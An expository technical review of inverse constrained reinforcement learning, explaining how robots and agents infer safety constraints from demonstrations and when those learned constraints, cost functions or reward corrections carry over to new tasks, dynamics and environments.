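# Transferring learned safety constraints to new tasks and environments

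## What a learned safety constraint is and what can change around it

A safety constraint is a condition that a robot, vehicle or other automated system must respect whatever its task, such as keeping clear of pedestrians, not breaking plates, or staying off ground that would overturn the vehicle. Engineers have usually written such conditions by hand. Since the late 2010s, a growing number of researchers in robotics and machine learning have instead tried to infer them from the behaviour of people or machines that already respect them. They call this inverse constraint learning or, in many papers, inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

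Much of the appeal of learning a safety constraint is that it could be reused. A rule against breaking plates should also hold for the next task, kitchen or robot. The problem of transfer is whether a constraint that a program learns in one setting, the source environment, still holds when someone relies on it in another, the target environment.

### Rewards, costs and limits

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a household robot that must make toast or clean the dishes without breaking the plates. The state is the situation at one moment, such as where the arm and the plates are. An action is a movement the robot can make. The dynamics determine which state follows from a state and an action. For example, a plate pushed past the edge of the counter falls. The reward is a number that scores progress on the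 task. Together, the states, actions, dynamics and reward form a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and one run of it produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial and error to maximize its expected total reward.

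Nothing in this package protects the plates, so if the reward counts only toast, the best policy may knock them aside. The designer could subtract a penalty for each broken plate, but the best policy would still break plates if doing so produced enough extra toast to outweigh the penalty. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou et al., 2019) makes this point about a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, where a hard constraint on how the arm holds the cup can guarantee safe behaviour but a softened penalty cannot.

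The standard way to keep the two apart is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function c, which assigns a penalty to states and actions, and a limit ε on the total:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here r is the reward, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over many runs. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

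The constraint is hard if ε = 0 and soft if ε is above 0. Costs are never negative, so under a hard constraint a policy must have no chance of reaching a state and action that carry a cost. If a broken plate has a cost of 1 and ε is 0.01, the robot may break an average of one plate per hundred runs, ignoring discounting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a soft constraint even permits visits to states whose cost is far above ε, provided they are rare enough.

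Whether a constraint is hard or soft matters for transfer. A hard constraint forbids certain states and actions, whatever the new reward. The effect of a soft constraint depends on how often the new dynamics lead to costly states. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned cost function keeps a safety guarantee in the target if the constraint is hard, within limits described below, but loses it if the constraint is soft.

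### Why people learn constraints instead of writing them

Some constraints are easy to write down, such as a limit on the torque of a joint. Others are hard to write down because they depend on many conditions at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a highway. A short gap to the next car is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but the gap has to be longer when cars are fast, traffic is thin and the weather is bad. An off-road vehicle has to avoid terrain that would flip it over. That rule is simple to say, but Qadri and colleagues (2025) note in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that it is hard to turn into a precise function.

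People also leave constraints unstated. Kim and colleagues observe that a user easily forgets to mention the plates, because a human helper would not need to be told. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* that some experts could not state the constraint if asked, because it is part of their skill.

The task is often much easier to state than the constraint. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) describe most reward functions as having the form "do this while not doing those other things", where only the second half is hard to write. Most methods therefore assume the demonstrator's reward is known and learn only the constraint. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner and colleagues (2023) consider this assumption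 unrealistic in many cases.

### The learning loop

The usual method needs a simulator that lacks the constraint, the reward for the task, and recordings of an expert who respects the constraint. Anwar and colleagues give an example with two bridges. In the real world, a lion sits on the lower bridge, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge, and the expert's detour is the only evidence that something is wrong with that route.

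The loop turns such detours into a constraint:

1. Train a policy for the known reward, subject to the constraint learned so far. In the first round there is none.
2. Compare it with the demonstrations, and find the states and actions through which it earns more reward than the demonstrator did.
3. Raise the cost of those states and actions.
4. Train again, and stop when the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

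The third step relies on an inference about motives. The demonstrator could have had the extra reward but passed it up, so if the demonstrator is competent and wants the same reward, something must have ruled that option out.

A small grid shows the rounds. A robot starts at S and has to reach G in as few moves as possible, going up, down, left or right. Broken glass covers the two cells marked #. The arrows show the demonstrator's route, which takes eight moves.

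```
      1   2   3   4   5
a     >   >   >   >   v
b     ^   .   #   .   v
c     S   .   #   .   G
```

The program has the grid and the route but no information about the glass.

| Round | Off limits so far | Shortest route | Cell marked next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 4 moves, straight along row c | c3 |
| 2 | c3 | 6 moves, through b3 | b3 |
| 3 | c3 and b3 | 8 moves, through a3 | none |

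In round 3 the best available route is as long as the demonstrator's, and the loop stops with the right answer. This was partly luck, because the demonstrator also avoided c2 and c4, and a barrier in column 2 or column 4 would explain the detour equally well.

Real problems have continuous states, so programs cannot mark cells one at a time. Anwar and colleagues train a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number near 1 if the pair is allowed and near 0 if it is not. Training raises the output for the expert's state-action pairs and lowers it for the current policy's. The objective also penalises prohibitions to keep them few. The policy is commonly trained on r − λc, the reward minus a weighted cost. The weight λ rises while the policy exceeds its cost limit and falls once the policy is below it.

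Kim and colleagues prove that a loop of this kind, run for long enough, yields a constraint under which a newly trained policy gets at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. This result covers the policy's behaviour on the original task and does not establish that the learned constraint is the true one. They argue that exact recovery is too much to expect, because the data are not enough to distinguish two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. Those states are often the ones that matter when the constraint is used elsewhere.

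Another drawback of the loop is that a policy trained in the real environment instead of a simulator may violate the constraint while learning it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by first learning a local model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations. They use the model to generate nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward, and treat these as the examples of forbidden behaviour, so no machine has to carry them out.

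### The maximum-entropy assumption

Demonstrators are not perfect, and a slightly roundabout route need not mean that anything is forbidden. The program needs a standard for how surprising a detour is. Most of the literature takes it from a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 for inferring rewards. It assumes that the demonstrator picks trajectories at random, but favours better ones exponentially, and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. Hence the name maximum entropy, entropy being a measure of unpredictability. Scobee and Sastry (2019) carried the model over to constraints in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a trajectory ξ and a set C of forbidden states and actions, the probability is

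P(ξ | C) = I(ξ, C) · exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C)

R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory. I(ξ, C) is 1 if the trajectory avoids everything in C and 0 otherwise. β measures how consistently the demonstrator chooses the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing it correctly. Z(C) adds up exp(β R) over all permitted trajectories, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

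On the grid above, with a reward of −1 per move and β = 1, the straight route of four moves is about 55 times (exp(4)) as probable as the demonstrated route of eight. Someone who repeatedly takes the eight-move route is therefore very unlikely to be on an unobstructed grid. Because the demonstrations and the reward are fixed, the program can make the demonstrations more probable only by shrinking Z(C), which means forbidding high-reward trajectories that the demonstrator did not take.

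Without a limit, this forbids safe cells too. With only the glass forbidden, nine routes of eight moves remain, so the demonstrated one has a probability of one in nine if only these shortest routes are counted. Forbidding all six cells that the demonstrator never entered leaves only the demonstrated route and raises its probability to 1, but four of those cells are safe. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm limits this by adding one prohibition at a time, always the one that removes the most probability without ruling out a demonstration. It stops when the next addition would bring the predicted behaviour only marginally closer to the demonstrations. This only partly solves the problem. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), who use the same formula in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, found the water tiles on a 6-by-6 grid from 20 trajectories, but also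 marked several dry tiles that no demonstrator had visited.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid and on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. In the second test, they learned the reward from people crossing the empty space, then inferred what had changed. The algorithm found the obstacle but also marked three cells outside it. It left some obstacle cells unmarked because the cells it had marked already made visits to the others unlikely. On the simulated grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, since nobody heading for the bottom-right corner would make that move anyway. These gaps do no harm in the source environment, but the missing ban would matter in a target environment where the goal lies up and to the left.

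The formula is exact only when the dynamics are deterministic, and it requires that no demonstration violate the constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) removes the restriction to deterministic dynamics by using a variant called causal entropy, which allows for chance in what follows an action.

### What can differ in the target

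A target environment can depart from the source in five ways, often in several at once.

- The task, and with it the reward. The robot that learned about plates while making toast now clears the table. This is the mildest case, and the original motive for much of the work: Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, give the example of a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.
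- The layout and the objects. In another kitchen the plates stand elsewhere, and a constraint stored as a set of coordinates now protects an empty shelf.
- The dynamics or the body. A heavier arm needs longer to stop. Qadri and colleagues argue that what a program learns is often the set of states from which the source machine could no longer be sure of avoiding harm, and that set changes with the machine.
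- The sensors or inputs. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 113 dimensions, and moved it to a simple point-shaped robot that shares almost none of them. They had to train the constraint again on the two inputs that both robots have, the x and y position.
- The correct constraint itself. The new road has a lower speed limit, or the new kitchen has a toddler in it.

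The last of these can be hard to distinguish from the others. Scobee and Sastry describe a car that never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s², because of its engine. The first number may be wrong on a different road, and the second may be wrong in a different car. In the recordings, exceeding either limit looks like something the driver avoids, so the behaviour alone does not reveal which limit comes from the road and which from the car.

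No method can supply the part of a constraint that exists only in the target environment. For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee that covers only the states and actions that violate the constraint in both environments.

### Why a copied policy is not a transferred constraint

A policy copied from the demonstrator is harder to reuse than the constraint alone, because it combines the constraint with a particular task and machine. If the goal on the grid moves from c5 to b4, the copied policy still goes along row a to the corner and down to c5, which is safe but misses the new goal. The constraint "not b3, not c3" still holds, and a new policy trained under it goes up, across to a4 and down one cell, reaching the new goal in six moves.

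Liu and colleagues note that small errors lead a copied policy into states the demonstrator never showed, where it makes further errors, and that copied policies are particularly hard to move to different dynamics. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) add that copying requires new expert recordings for every new task. Some recent methods for safe behaviour, such as the algorithm of Papadopoulos and Vouros, learn a safe policy directly without trying to recover the constraint, so only the policy can be transferred.

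Transferring a constraint, in the strict sense, means keeping the constraint and discarding the policy. For example, *ILCL* (2025), a paper on constraints that involve the order of events, learns constraints in training environments, then trains a new policy under them in each new, randomly generated environment.

### What counts as success

Yue and colleagues judge a transferred constraint first by safety and then by optimality. The new policy should not violate the target's true constraint, and it should earn close to the most reward that constraint allows. Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a constraint that blocks everything the expert did not do will prevent most violations, but it will also keep the policy from doing much of its task.

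The robot experiments of Anwar and colleagues show how this can escape notice. They compared their method with two simpler ones, one of which, based on imitation, did as well as theirs in the source environment. They then moved the constraints learned on the four-legged robot to the point-shaped robot and to a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Policies trained with the simpler methods' constraints still committed no violations, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though every run of that agent ended at its first violation. Only the policies trained with the constraints from their method matched the expert.

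A transferred constraint must also permit at least one policy that can complete the new task. If the program had forbidden all six unvisited cells on the grid, no permitted policy could reach a goal moved to b4. A constraint can also rule out every policy for numerical reasons. The network of Anwar and colleagues never outputs exactly 1, so every action has a cost above zero, and no policy could meet a limit of exactly zero. They set the limit slightly above zero, so even a constraint meant to be hard is a very strict soft one during training.

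## Choosing demonstrations that narrow the constraint down

The choice of demonstrations largely determines whether a learned constraint allows the actions a new task requires. A demonstrator may avoid a place because it is forbidden or because there is nothing to gain there, and demonstrations of a single task often fit both explanations.

### One detour, three explanations

On the grid below, a robot moves up, down, left or right, and the demonstrator wants to get from S to G in as few moves as possible. The straight route takes three moves, but the demonstrator goes through row a and takes five.

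```
      1   2   3   4
a     >   >   >   v
b     S   .   .   G
c     .   .   .   .
```

A demonstrator in a hurry takes two extra moves only if the straight route is closed, so b2, b3 or both must be forbidden. The recording fits all three cases, because the shortest permitted route in each takes five moves. The demonstrator also stayed out of row c, but a route along row c would have been no shorter, so its cells may be safe or forbidden.

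Repeating the trip helps only if the demonstrator varies the route, because the same route produces the same recording every time. For example, a demonstrator who moves down from a3 to b3 even once shows that b3 is safe.

A demonstration with a different start and goal can settle which cells are forbidden. From c3 to a3, the two-move route passes through b3 and no other doubtful cell. If the demonstrator takes it, b3 is safe and b2 must be the forbidden cell. If the demonstrator goes around through column 4 instead, b3 is forbidden, and a trip from c2 to a2 would test whether b2 is too.

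Some methods keep the whole set of cost functions that fit the demonstrations instead of picking one. The methods below try to shrink that set, either by choosing the demonstrations or by adding assumptions.

### What a declined shortcut proves

Chou, Berenson and Ozay turn this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Write cost(ξ) for whatever the task makes the demonstrator minimise along a trajectory ξ, such as path length. This is separate from the safety penalty c. For an optimal demonstration ξ*, consider the set

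{ ξ : cost(ξ) < cost(ξ*), ξ obeys the dynamics and control limits, ξ has the same start and goal }

The unknown constraint is the only thing left that could have ruled these trajectories out, so all of them must be unsafe.

The program divides the space into cells and assigns each cell z a label O(z), 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Every cell on a demonstration must be labeled 0, and every trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the task objective must contain at least one cell labeled 1. On the grid above, the trip from S to G gives O(b2) + O(b3) ≥ 1. If the demonstrator then walks straight from c3 to a3, O(b3) = 0, so O(b2) = 1.

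Real problems have too many trajectories that do better than the demonstration on the task's objective to list them all, so the program samples them by repeatedly changing the demonstration at random. A long alternative is weak evidence because any of its cells could be the unsafe one. The program therefore also varies short pieces of a demonstration and keeps the rest fixed. If an alternative differs from the demonstration in only one cell, that cell must be unsafe.

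The gain is large in a small test on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many remain possible.

| Demonstrations | Using only the safe routes | Adding the declined shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in two cells. No further demonstration can distinguish these sets, because no start and goal on this grid have a more efficient route that passes through just one of the two cells.

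Chou, Berenson and Ozay also prove a more general limit: if the system moves at most Δx per step, safe demonstrations can prove only an outer shell of the forbidden region unsafe, and that shell is Δx thick. The program can identify a state as unsafe only if the rest of the trajectory is known to be safe. The states just before and after it must therefore be safe, which puts the unsafe state at most one step from a safe one. For continuous motion, the shell shrinks to the boundary. More demonstrations cannot prove the interior unsafe, which could matter if the target machine takes longer steps and can land beyond the shell.

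The program often cannot learn even the whole shell. If the task is to minimise path length, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter alternative, so the program learns little along long straight edges. A machine with limited steering can take fewer alternative paths, which also gives the program less evidence.

The argument holds only if the task cost and dynamics are known and the demonstrator is nearly optimal. If the demonstrator may be up to 10% worse than optimal, a route 5% shorter than the demonstrated one could be safe but overlooked. In a driving simulator with human drivers, the program treated alternatives whose task cost was below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and assigned those between 90% and 100% a probability of being unsafe. The errors were larger than in any of the paper's other experiments.

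### Making the shortcuts without driving them

Zhang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, apply the same argument to a constraint in the form of a neural network. Their program generates the shortcuts with the learned model of the dynamics mentioned earlier:

1. Take a short stretch of a demonstration and add random noise to its controls, several times over.
2. Run the original and the altered controls through the learned model from the same starting state.
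3. Compare their rewards, including an estimate of the reward still obtainable after the stretch ends.
4. Keep the alternatives that come out ahead, and train the network to mark them as forbidden.

The estimate in step 3 guards against moves that earn immediate reward but lead to a dead end. If the model and the estimate are exact and the demonstrator is optimal, every alternative that scores higher than the demonstration must violate the constraint somewhere. At a constrained optimum, the gradients of the reward and the constraint, suitably weighted, cancel out, so a second part of the training penalises constraints for which they do not cancel out on the demonstrations.

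On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robots, violations were 35% to 97% lower than with ICSDICE, although ICSDICE had 200,000 additional recorded steps. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand, while the total reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

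These tests applied each constraint in the environment where it was learned. For transfer, the main weakness is that the generated alternatives lie close to the demonstrations, where the learned model is most reliable. They don't determine what the constraint allows farther away, so someone still has to choose demonstrations that cover those cases.

### One constraint for several tasks

Kim and colleagues get this wider coverage from several tasks that share the same constraint and dynamics. But with a single task, forbidding every unvisited state improves the match with the expert, as the grid with the broken glass showed.

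Their remedy is a game between a constraint player and one policy player per task. In each round, every policy player finds the best policy for its own task under the current constraint. The constraint player then compares all the policies with all the experts and picks a single new constraint. With K tasks, the objective is

max over c, min over π₁…π_K, max over λ₁…λ_K ≥ 0 of  Σᵢ [ J(πᵢᴱ, rᵢ − λᵢc) − J(πᵢ, rᵢ − λᵢc) ]

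J(π, f) is the expected total of f when policy π runs. For task i, rᵢ is the known reward, πᵢᴱ the expert, πᵢ the trained policy and λᵢ the weight on the constraint. Each term of the sum can be rearranged as

(expert's reward − policy's reward) + λᵢ (policy's cost − expert's cost)

The policy players make the sum smaller by earning more than the experts, while the constraint player makes it larger by placing costs where the policies go and the experts do not. Since one constraint has to serve all tasks, banning a place that any expert uses raises that expert's cost, which works against the constraint player. On the grid above, if an expert crosses b3 in one task, b3 is a poor place for a ban in every task.

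To identify the constraint completely, the proof by Kim and colleagues uses as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be optimal and limited by the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. For the 12-cell grid with four moves, that is 48 experts.

A policy needs the constraint only where its reward leads it. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a smaller number of them is enough to learn policies that, on average over new tasks from that distribution, are nearly as safe as the experts and get nearly as much reward. The number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with (T/ε)², where T is the length of a run and ε is the permitted error per step, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Under this guarantee, a policy can still do badly on an unusual task, and tasks from outside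 the distribution are not covered.

The game was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but incurred a cost of 1 for every step inside one. The ten tasks started at points on the left and ended at different cells on the right, and the experiment was run with three random seeds. With data from all ten tasks, the policies matched the experts in reward and violations after one round, and later rounds recovered approximately the whole maze. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the strictest value in each cell, also failed.

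The robot was trained and tested on the same ten tasks, so the experiment shows that several tasks can reveal the walls. Only the theory supports using the learned constraint on unseen tasks. The method also requires the reward for every task, which ordinary driving records, for example, do not contain.

### Staying inside what demonstrators have done

CoCoRL, the method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, does not need to be given the rewards. It describes each demonstrator by the average totals of some known features. Suppose the features are the seconds per trip spent above 50 km/h and within 10 metres of another car. Driver A averages (40, 10) and driver B averages (10, 30). Both are safe, but the program is not given their destinations or the limits they observed.

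CoCoRL permits any policy whose averages lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators' averages, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. With two drivers, the hull is the line segment between their averages. A policy that averages (25, 20) lies at the midpoint of that segment, so CoCoRL permits it.

The safety proof is short. Let f(π) be the vector of average feature totals of a policy π, and assume that each true constraint has the form φ·f(π) ≤ ε, with unknown weights φ and an unknown limit ε. A policy in the hull has f(π) = Σ wᵢ f(πᵢ), where the πᵢ are the demonstrators and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Then

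φ·f(π) = Σ wᵢ φ·f(πᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ ε = ε

Every demonstrator satisfies the limit, so their weighted average does too. The proof does not use the reward, and the demonstrators must be safe but need not be optimal.

A policy that averages (10, 10) speeds no more than B and follows other cars no more closely than A, but CoCoRL forbids it because it is off the segment. CoCoRL does not assume that less speeding is better, so it cannot rule out that slow driving is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. A third safe driver who averages (5, 5) would bring (10, 10) inside the hull.

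Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay old behaviour, which could be very poor on a new task. How serious this is depends on the features. If they count visits to every state and action, the hull contains only mixtures of what the demonstrators did. With coarser features, many different policies have the same feature averages, so the learner has more room for new behaviour, but the designer must be sure that the features capture everything the constraint depends on. The multi-task game can allow behaviour outside the hull because it uses more information, namely the rewards and a limited class of possible constraints.

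The hull grows as demonstrations accumulate. If the demonstrators are optimal or nearly optimal, and their rewards come from the same distribution as the new ones, the reward lost to excess caution eventually falls to zero. This can take a long time, because the number of corners to discover rises steeply with the number of features.

The transfer tests began on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the robot could visit only a limited number of times. Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL remained safe with new goals, and also when a fifth of the robot's moves were replaced with random ones on the training grid but not on the test grid. The proof does not use the dynamics, so it still holds in the target environment if the features keep their meaning and the true limits do not change. Choosing the best of the original demonstrators' policies for each new goal was equally safe on the original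 grid but became unsafe when the dynamics changed. Three methods that learned a reward or penalty instead of a constraint were unsafe in every setting.

In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right at an intersection and then had to drive straight on. In another test, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. It was safe in both tests, but when the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then defaulted to standing still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high rewards.

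### When the constraint varies between tasks

These multi-task methods all assume that the tasks share one constraint. *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) allows each task its own reward and constraint, as long as the tasks are similar. The method learns a starting point for both, so that a few demonstrations of a new task are enough to infer its reward and constraint.

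For each training task, the program adjusts the shared reward by one small step and fits a constraint to a few demonstrations, with a penalty for differing from the shared constraint. It then checks how well the result predicts further demonstrations of the same task and adjusts the shared starting point to improve that prediction. After many tasks, the starting point contains what the tasks have in common.

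They tested this on a real drone that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The positions of the goal and obstacles changed between tasks. There were 50 training tasks and 10 test tasks, with one demonstration for each test task.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point for reward and constraint | 96% | 2% |
| Starting point from simply pooling all training data | 71% | 11% |
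| No starting point | 62% | 16% |
| Shared starting point for the reward only | 45% | 33% |

The row for simple pooling shows that extra data explain only part of the improvement, since the program did better when it trained to adapt quickly.

Liu and Zhu prove that the error on a new task grows with the difference between the places its expert visits and those the training experts visited. Nobody can calculate this difference before seeing the new expert. The method reduces the number of demonstrations needed on the new task but still requires at least one safe demonstration there.

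### Several environments, and what they reveal about rewards

More tasks in one environment cannot always distinguish between explanations of an expert's behavior, but demonstrations in an environment with different dynamics can help. Suppose an expert always presses the left of two levers, which opens a door. The expert could be rewarded for pressing the left lever or for opening the door. In a second room, where the right lever opens the door, the expert's choice of lever shows which reward explains the behavior.

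Researchers have worked this out mainly for rewards. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learned reward is sure to carry over to new dynamics and new constraints only if the true reward is known up to an added constant. It also shows that safety constraints can make the reward harder to identify. Earlier work found that demonstrations in as few as two environments can be enough if their dynamics differ in the right way. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues build on that result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), which examines which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain.

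Their program first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, which gives it a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment P with the largest information gain,

g(P) = ‖ H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2) ‖

The matrix H_P measures how much changing each part of the reward would change the expert's behaviour in P. H is the sum of these matrices over the demonstrations so far, and the bars denote the largest eigenvalue. The gain is high when behaviour in P depends strongly on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Demonstrations in P cannot reveal a part of the reward that has no effect on behaviour there.

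In a test with 100 small mazes, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by the program gave as good a reward as 100 demonstrations taken from the mazes in turn. The program often chose mazes with no reachable goal. Demonstrations can be informative even in these impossible tasks, because the simulated expert wandered evenly through the open cells, which showed that none of them was worth more than another.

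Another test measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The training environments differed from one another either evenly or unevenly. The losses below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Source of demonstrations | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Actively chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
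| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, nearly all the benefit came from having several of them, and choosing among them added little. Choice mattered when some were near-duplicates and others were unusual. These results come from the version that skipped the initial round of all environments, which did slightly better than the full procedure. Villin and colleagues also prove that part of the loss in a new environment cannot be reduced by more demonstrations, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals.

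None of these results is about safety constraints. The expert in this theory has no forbidden actions and takes each available action some of the time, so its behaviour gives information about the reward everywhere it can go. An expert under a hard constraint never enters the forbidden region, which leaves most of that region unproven, as the shell result shows. The idea behind the lever example still applies, however. For the car whose speed and acceleration limits could each come from the road or the engine, recordings of a more powerful car on the same road would help to tell which.

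### More tasks, more environments or more repetitions

Someone who can record only a few more demonstrations has to choose which ones. Repeating the same task is worthwhile if the demonstrator is inconsistent, because repetition separates deliberate detours from accidental ones. It also improves the averages that CoCoRL relies on, although halving the error takes four times as many recordings of each demonstrator. If a consistent demonstrator keeps avoiding the same two cells, more repetitions will not reveal which one is forbidden.

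Demonstrating more tasks is the better choice when the layout and the machine will stay the same and only the goal will change. The most useful tasks are those whose most efficient route passes through only one place of uncertain safety, preferably one that the new task is likely to need. A demonstration that only resolves doubt about a place no future task will visit is wasted.

If the target machine moves differently from the one in the demonstrations, the demonstrations should include varied dynamics, even if that means covering fewer tasks. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on learning rewards rather than constraints, but the reasoning also applies to constraints. For example, demonstrating more tasks with the same car will not show whether the driver or the engine limits its speed. Another option is to learn a constraint separately under each of several dynamics and keep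 only what the learned constraints have in common.

The same constraint may not apply in every task or environment, so adding new ones carries a risk that repetition mostly avoids. The method of Chou, Berenson and Ozay permanently treats every cell that a demonstrator enters as safe. A single recording from a day when the road was open, or from a driver who broke the rule, therefore removes a real prohibition, and adding more demonstrations from careful drivers cannot restore it.

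## Separating the constraint from the reward of the original task

Demonstrated behaviour reflects both the task and the constraint, so a learning algorithm has to separate the two before the constraint can be reused. One approach learns an explicit cost function with a limit on the total cost. Another learns a reward correction, a term Δr(s, a) added to the task reward so that the demonstrated behaviour scores best. Both can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the source environment, but they can lead to different behaviour when the reward or the dynamics change.

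### The case for a reward correction

The standard loop trains the policy on r − λc, where the weight and the cost appear only as the product λc. A cost of 2 with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 6 with a weight of 1. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this to simplify the loop. If the candidate cost functions include every positive multiple of each candidate, the program can fix λ at 1 and learn c alone. With πᴱ for the expert and J for the expected total, as before, the objective is

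max over c, min over π of  J(πᴱ, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, except that part of the reward is already known and the learned −c is the correction to it. The condition rules out a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues use, because multiples of its output can exceed 1. Hugessen and colleagues let the output grow and instead penalise the squared cost of the expert's behaviour, which keeps that cost near zero.

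Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of a region along one axis. Across five random seeds, the full version of the method earned more reward before the first violation than an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method, and it generally violated the constraint in fewer episodes. But the results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues reran the older method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing λ.

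*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up demonstration, applies the method to small robot cars on a model road. The known reward was for speed, and the program learned from a simulated expert the rule of staying in the right-hand lane. On a large simulated loop, the car spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as a car trained on speed alone. A car trained on a hand-designed reward stayed in its lane but barely moved. The best policy from a small simulated loop also managed a few turns on a real one. That trial transferred the finished policy to the real car rather than the correction, so it is only weak evidence about reusing the correction.

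Neither set of experiments used a learned correction for a new task. Hugessen and colleagues argue that the correction can transfer as well as the usual cost function, because the two differ only by a constant factor. The user can put the correction into a new constrained problem and choose λ again.

### How a new reward cancels the correction

Yue and colleagues examine the effect of adding the old correction, unadjusted, to a new reward. In their example, a robot can take an unsafe path through a forbidden state or a safe path around it. The unsafe path earns a reward of 2 and the safe path earns 1, but the demonstrator takes the safe one. Any penalty above 1 on the forbidden state explains this choice. The table uses a penalty of 1.5 and a target in which the rewards have shifted by 0.5.

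| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the unsafe path | 2 | 2.5 |
| Reward of the safe path | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe path after the correction of −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best path with the correction | safe | unsafe |
| Best path under a hard constraint | safe | safe |

The correction fails because the demonstration shows only that the penalty must exceed 1, not by how much. A penalty of 3 would have been enough in this target, but not in one where the unsafe path gives a reward of 5.

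A designer who knows the largest reward any future task can offer could choose a penalty that is always large enough. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses such a penalty in a proof. If a run has L steps and each step's reward is between −R and R, the total rewards of two runs can differ by at most 2LR. A penalty larger than 2LR therefore ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. A learned correction may be smaller than this, because a much smaller one can already make the demonstrated behaviour optimal in the source task.

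Yue and colleagues also give a general condition for failure. Moving from source to target changes the long-run value of each action, because the rewards, dynamics and best policy are different. The correction had made the forbidden action worse than the alternatives by some margin. If the changes favour that action by more than this margin, the robot will choose it.

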